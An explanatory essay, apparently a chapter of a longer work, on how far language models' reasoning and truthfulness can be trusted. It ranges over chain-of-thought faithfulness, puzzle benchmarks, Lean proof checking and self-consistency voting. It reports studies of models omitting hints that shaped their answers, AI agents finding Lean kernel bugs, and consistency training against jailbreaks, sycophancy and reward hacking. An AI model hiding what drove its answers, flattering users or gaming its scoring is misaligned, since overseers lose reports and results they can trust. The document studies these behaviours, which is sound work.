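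Large models' written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These omissions make a chain of thought an unreliable record of what caused the answer, but they don't show that written steps are useless. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question in a single pass and then write an argument for that answer. On longer problems, it depends more on what it has written. In an experiment from the spectrum theory paper, Qwen3-14B could attend only to the question and the last 70 tokens of its reasoning. It kept 75% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,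 although its correct solutions typically ran to about 1,000 tokens. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead of the last 70, it solved none.

Training can produce either behaviour. Wang and colleagues' small transformers used a written step when errors in those steps were rare and ignored it when errors became common.

### Apple's puzzles

If a model can apply one step at a time, it should be able to follow a simple procedure for as long as it has room to write. Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, tested this with four puzzles whose size they could vary:

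- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue pieces in a row by sliding and jumping. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
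- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

A program checked every move. On small puzzles, non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached this point they also wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

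In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong within 50 moves with 12. It nearly always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, this is a frequency effect on a task whose rules are all in the prompt, which counts against the view that these models were simply applying those rules.

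### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. Models also sometimes cut long lists of moves short on purpose. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in most trials, though there were only a few trials.

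The first objection is right, and a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* uses only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution exists. Output limits explain less of the failure on Tower of Hanoi, since by Lawsen's own estimate 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and cutting the answer short to save space would not have produced an illegal move. The programs are also weak evidence of reasoning, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have recalled the code.

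Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out output limits as a cause of failure, but the model still began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to avoid a forbidden grouping. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

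### Small errors and hard steps

A sudden fall in accuracy need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention build up over a long task until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it simplifies to

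accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy changes as follows:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

The model follows the same procedure with the same noise throughout, but its score appears to collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. A good fit shows that a steep fall in accuracy is compatible with one imperfect procedure, but it does not prove that attention errors are the cause.

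Some steps are also much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong on any given move at most 8% of the time, so repeated voting can remove nearly all the errors. If votes are independent and right 92% of the time, all wrong votes go to the same move, and voting continues until one move leads by five, the wrong move wins about once in 200,000 decisions. The model would then get all 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle right about 98% of the time.

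Voting worked much worse on Checker Jumping because the errors were concentrated on a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. On those moves, adding votes makes the wrong choice more likely to win. In Krestnikov's corpora, whether the truth could prevail also depended on whether the errors were scattered or coherent. The hard moves varied from model to model, so they depend partly on what each model learned. Asking o4-mini for several moves ahead let it solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, where voting had failed beyond 11. Pushkin and Abbé's explanation is that a wrong move soon leads to a contradiction, which the model can notice and correct.

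Current models still perform worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event triggers the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step scenes as on short ones, but its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### What Lean checks

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's results with the successes of similar models soon afterwards. These models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt. Much of the mathematics that followed came with computer-checkable proofs, usually in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of verified mathematics called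 Mathlib.

A proof of modus ponens in Lean takes one line:

```
theorem mp (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

P and Q can be any statements, h is a proof of "if P then Q", and p is a proof of P. The theorem is that Q follows, and the text after ":=" proves it by applying h to p. Lean would reject "p" alone there, because p proves P and not Q. In longer proofs too, according to Lean's own textbook, every step has to rest on earlier definitions and theorems, "all the way down to basic axioms and rules". A small program called the kernel makes the final check, and how plausible a step sounds doesn't affect the result.

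Lean checks that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. In Lean too, any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, which makes such a proof worthless, so readers need to know what a proof assumes. Lean's Comparator tool checks a proof against a separately written statement of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms.

They also need to know what the formal theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. Some statements are much harder to read. The formal statement of the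 classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes, and AI agents have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's developers added more checkers after bugs came to light in August 2026. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it in November to recheck an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked.

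### New theorems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three did not.

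A paper can include Lean code that does not check its main result. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to settle since 1960, but the code covers only one of its corollaries.

In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that getting from one corner of a polytope to another never requires following more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but the distance might still have been limited by some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.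 The new proof shows that no such limit exists, because there are polytopes with d dimensions and 2d faces whose greatest distance grows faster than any power of d.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open group project in 2010 that tried and failed to settle the conjecture. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that some researchers had expected it to be true and others false. A model that counted these conflicting opinions might have guessed the right verdict, but it could not have found a proof that nobody had written. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the proof runs to 57 pages and has passed Lean's check.

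### Valid however the model found it

A machine-checked proof is a valid deduction from its axioms, whatever produced it, just as a correct sum is still correct if someone guessed it. Floridi and colleagues' objection about token completion therefore applies only to how a model produces the proof.

The new theorems show that models do more than repeat their corpus. The model may well have recombined familiar techniques, much as a model that has learned every arrow in a graph can write new paths, and much human mathematics is done the same way. But anyone who explains this statistically has to accept that weighing patterns can produce long, valid arguments about questions the corpus doesn't answer.

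The proofs are also evidence against Brette's prediction that a good statistical model of inconsistent text will never produce consistent reasoning, at least for systems built on such a model. They may not be evidence against it for a model that has had only pretraining, since the consistency could have come from further training and repeated attempts.

A finished proof does not show how the model chose its steps. If a proof needs 50 correct choices, a model that makes each one correctly 98% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in three, and one that does so 80% of the time will succeed in about one in 70,000. Given enough attempts and a checker, both can find the same proof. Blind guessing among ten options at each step would practically never succeed, so the model's choices must be far better than chance. They could still come from either explicit rules or a learned sense of what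 usually works. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch proof took or how far people steered the work.

Mathematicians also rely on intuition to choose a step and on logic to justify it. The difference is how much of the justification the model does itself. The three withdrawn papers came from the same release as the checked proofs. With no formal check to stop it, a wrong sign in one paper spread to the other two.

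## How far to trust a model's reasoning and truthfulness

Most questions people ask language models come with no formal check at all. Someone who asks when a duke received his title wants a true date. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks what it requires wants a conclusion that follows from the text. Anyone who asks a model how sure it is relies on it to report what it internally represents. A model can deserve one of these kinds of trust without the others, and each needs different checks:

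| What a person trusts | Checks that bear on it | What the checks leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A stated fact is true | Independent sources, measurements | Whether the sources share an error |
| A conclusion follows from the premises | Proof checkers, recalculation, rewording the problem | Whether the premises are true |
| The model reports what it represents | Probes, changes to the network's internals, planted hints | Whether what it represents is true |

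### Agreement measures stability

The cheapest check is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model has learned a widespread falsehood and gives it 70% of the probability, with the other 30% on the truth. The falsehood wins a vote of five independent samples if it appears at least three times, which has the probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

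The vote among five samples returns the falsehood about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single answer. A vote among 25 samples returns it about 98% of the time. If all five samples agree, they are 69 times as likely to agree on the falsehood as on the truth.

Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's most probable answer. The samples add no evidence about the world, because they all come from the same weights. Voting among the samples helps when the correct answer is already the most probable one, as it often is when the errors are spread across many different answers.

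Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting among a model's answers, using 64 samples on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

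Agreement among sampled answers does not guarantee that they are correct either. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight sampled answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical tests, and 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Polling different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

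Models make fewer errors when they write out their reasoning, but those errors are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning. Across five tests, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little.

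### Confidence and abstention

A model's confidence might help to show whether answers that agree are correct. Bahuguna measured Qwen's confidence as the ratio between the probability of the answer letter it wrote and that of the next-best letter. This ratio carried some information about correctness across different questions, but it did not help to choose between rival answers to the same question. Even in samples where Qwen disagreed with its own most common answer, the median ratio was at least 700 million to one. By that point Qwen had written an argument for the letter, so the probability may mostly reflect whether the letter fits the argument.

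Althoubi compared seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, using eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat plain voting. When the smaller Qwen3 model answered without reasoning, answers it gave a high probability were more likely to be correct than its other answers, but with reasoning they were more likely to be wrong.

Asking a model to state its confidence gives mixed results. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still helped distinguish the two. Depending on the prompt, a random AI message received a more AI-like rating than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini, this happened only 20% to 34% of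 the time, which is worse than guessing.

A system can also decline to answer when its samples disagree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this on tasks that take several actions. Requiring more agreement lowered the error rate on the tasks the system completed, but left more tasks undone. However, 61% of Claude's errors came on tasks where its runs consistently went wrong, so declining when runs disagreed could not prevent them. Voting added at most two percentage points, because an early mistake often determined the rest of a run.

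Abstention can make a model look more logical than it is, because a model that abstains on both whether a claim follows and whether its negation follows never contradicts itself. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) calls this vacuous coherence and proposes a measure to detect it. Extra reasoning can also produce unjustified abstentions, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Gu and Chen's test.

### Choosing answers that fit together

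Some methods compare a model's answers to different questions and look for a set that can all be true. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model that answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether sparrows have feet. The paper's method, ConCoRD, does not change the model's weights. A second model estimates which candidate answers imply or contradict one another, and a logic solver looks for the combination with the highest score. Choosing an answer with probability p multiplies the score by p/(1 − p), and violating a relation to which the second model assigns probability r multiplies it by 1 − r.

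One of their examples asks for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia, and the model's favourite answer to both is Tbilisi. The table uses invented probabilities and takes r as 0.9 for the contradiction between the two answers:

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score if the model gives Tbilisi 60% for Afghanistan and 90% for Georgia | Score if it gives Tbilisi 95% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.35 | 2.85 |
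| Kabul | Tbilisi | 6.00 | 0.08 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 0.17 | 12.67 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With the first set of probabilities, the solver corrects the mistake. With the second, the model assigns a higher probability to its wrong answer than to its right one, so the solver keeps the wrong answer and changes the right one to match, which leaves two answers that are consistent but both wrong.

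The method helped on average. For one question-answering model, consistency rose from 83.5% to 92.0%, and F1, an accuracy score for yes-or-no answers that are mostly "no", rose from 0.831 to 0.914. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated relations with ones that people had collected, consistency rose further, to 93.4%, but F1 fell to 0.862, so the more consistent answers were less accurate.

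Deductive closure training changes the model itself. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses no outside data. The model writes some claims, then writes others that the first ones imply or contradict. It estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a program selects the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result. This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%, compared with 77.5% when they skipped the consistency step.

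They also tested pairs of claims, one true and one false, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% after. The published accuracy figures imply that it called both false in 18.4% of pairs before and 27.6% after, so part of the apparent gain in coherence came from saying "false" more often. It also got both claims right more often, in 36.8% of pairs before training and 49.6% after.

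Akyürek and colleagues' method can help a model infer the consequences of new facts. After a model was trained on facts about who someone's parent is, its accuracy on reversed questions was 48.3% with this method, compared with 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, though its accuracy in the original direction was lower, at 87.9% compared with 95.3%. The researchers warn that someone could also use the method to teach a model a logically consistent set of falsehoods.

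### Training for agreement

Other training methods reward consistency without working out which statements follow from which. One records a model's answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt adds a misleading cue, such as the user's own opinion. Another trains the network's internal numbers to match across the two prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that matching answers protected better against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), while matching internal numbers barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Neither method needs a correct answer, so if the model answers the plain question wrongly, training teaches it to repeat the error.

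Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested these two methods and five others on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. It usually increased sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong sum, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Africa and Mani's explanation is that pressure to agree weakens behaviour that changes easily from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. However, much of the reduction in easily changed misbehaviour came simply from training the models on their own outputs.

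Reinforcement learning can also use agreement, by rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer. This works surprisingly well in mathematics. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each training step adds up the effects of many problems. Correct answers push the weights in a shared direction, while unrelated errors push them in different directions and mostly cancel. If each reward is wrong independently with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the update from correct rewards. With 30% of rewards wrong, it is 40% as large but points the same way. When the researchers reversed the same share of rewards by a common rule, the update no longer pointed in this direction.

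The method should therefore fail on shared misconceptions, much as training from scratch failed to remove Krestnikov's coherent errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens on a single problem. A popular wrong answer wins the vote, the reward makes it more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper proposes giving more weight in the vote to answers that pass an external check.

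Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers should train models for consistency, because many failures become visible only when someone compares answers. They accept that a model could avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers, and they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also point out that training a model to state its chance of being right requires knowing which answers were right, which consistency alone cannot show.

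### What sources and proofs add

Retrieved documents add information from outside the model. *Unanimously Wrong* gave models evidence against their unanimous answers. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Simply telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers, so the content of the documents mattered.

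Right answers are more common, however, so even a low rate of change affects many of them. Suppose 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, the share in one of the medical tests. If 20% of the wrong answers and 4.4% of the right ones change, that is 27 wrong answers and 38 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a reason to investigate or abstain, but a poor reason to adopt the new answer. The test would also miss about four fifths of the wrong answers, because they would not change.

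A citation lets a reader check where a claim came from, but it doesn't help if the source is wrong or every source copied the same mistake. Formal verification can show that a conclusion follows from its premises without showing that the premises are true. Neither can settle the date of a dukedom if the surviving records conflict, recover a fact that nobody wrote down, or show whether a model's account of its own reasoning is accurate.

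### Whether coherence norms apply

People generally think it is a mistake to believe both a claim and its negation. It is less clear that a language model makes a mistake when it gives contradictory answers, since it learned from text that contradicts itself. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that whether norms of coherence apply to a model depends on how developers trained it. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model that has had only pretraining are defective only if they predict text badly. Those states are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world. Such a model is arational, like a toaster, so the norms do not apply to it. Further training for truthfulness can give its internal states a new purpose, and then the norms do apply.

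This makes the purpose of training more important than the model's abilities, which some will find odd. The makers of a thermometer also want its readings to be true, but few people think a thermometer has beliefs. Aiming at truth may be necessary for belief but not sufficient. Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe is true, and that they are sometimes wrong.

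Applying the norms to degrees of belief requires a way to measure those degrees. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and divide the total probability of affirmative replies by the combined probability of affirmative and negative ones. If affirmative replies have a probability of 0.6, negative replies 0.2, and replies that avoid the question the remaining 0.2, the model's degree of belief in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

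They then apply an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. These add up to more than 1, so they break the rules of probability. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0:

| Degrees of belief in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
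| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the facts are, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to avoid the incoherent one. This is not a reason to prefer 0.6 and 0.4 to other coherent pairs, such as 0.1 and 0.9, which may be much further from the truth.

It is hard to test whether models follow these norms, because a contradictory answer might mean either that a model failed to be coherent or that it succeeded in learning a contradictory corpus. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose pretraining models on text whose consistency they control. In related work, they found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data was, which they take as evidence that the norms have some effect. But a model that only copied the proportions in its data would produce the same result.

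Developers have reason to want coherent answers whether or not a model believes anything. Pres and colleagues defend consistency partly because it makes a model's behaviour easier to predict and audit.

### Honesty without a single settled belief

Lying means asserting something contrary to what one believes. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's beliefs by its answers, so, as they acknowledge, their measure cannot detect a lie. Detecting one requires evidence about the network's internals.

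Laubrock compared what probes could detect inside six open models with what the models answered. For statements containing "not", probes could distinguish true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Further training after pretraining corrected this. When the models judged whether texts came from people or AI, the same kind of training made their answers worse on average, although probes could still distinguish the texts. In another experiment, training on 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news articles improved judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed judgements of chat messages. Training a model to report accurately on one kind of text can therefore make its reports on another kind less accurate.

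The internal signal can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with an empty prompt and 11.8% after a prompt about "opposite day", a game in which people say the opposite of what they mean. After conversations about consciousness and chakras, it still answered 95.0% correctly, but an internal direction that usually marked factual answers scored some false answers above true ones. A probe that detects lies well in one context may therefore do so poorly in another.

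An honest model's answer may reasonably change when the context changes what the person is asking or adds relevant evidence, but it should not change to match the person's opinion. Requiring the same answer everywhere seems too strict, since a false answer in a game of opposite day deceives nobody who asked to play. Where the model has learned conflicting claims, honesty would also require it to report the conflict. For example, it could report that some sources date the dukedom to 1515 and others to 1492, without believing either date. To do this, the model must recall both dates, and even the best models on ElephantBench recalled both answers for only about half of the questions.

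### The case for more trust and for less

Leading models are much more stable than Brette's argument suggests, and this is the best reason to trust them more. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same questions repeatedly. On average, each model held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and it gave the same position every time on 71% to 94% of questions. The method mostly catches obvious contradictions, so subtler ones may remain. But if a person gives such a model clear premises, lets it reason in writing and checks the steps, they have good grounds to rely on the conclusion. Machine-checked proofs show that this can work even for problems that people had failed to solve.

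The best argument for trusting models less is that the same stability makes errors harder to notice. A model that has learned a popular falsehood can repeat it in every sample and defend it in writing, and other models may agree. The person asking then sees the same signs of reliability as when the answer is true, and most everyday questions have no proof checker. The stability also may not last through further training. In the same study, models fine-tuned for narrow purposes contradicted themselves much more, though most of them did no worse on a standard mathematics test. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents would need to retest the model's consistency.
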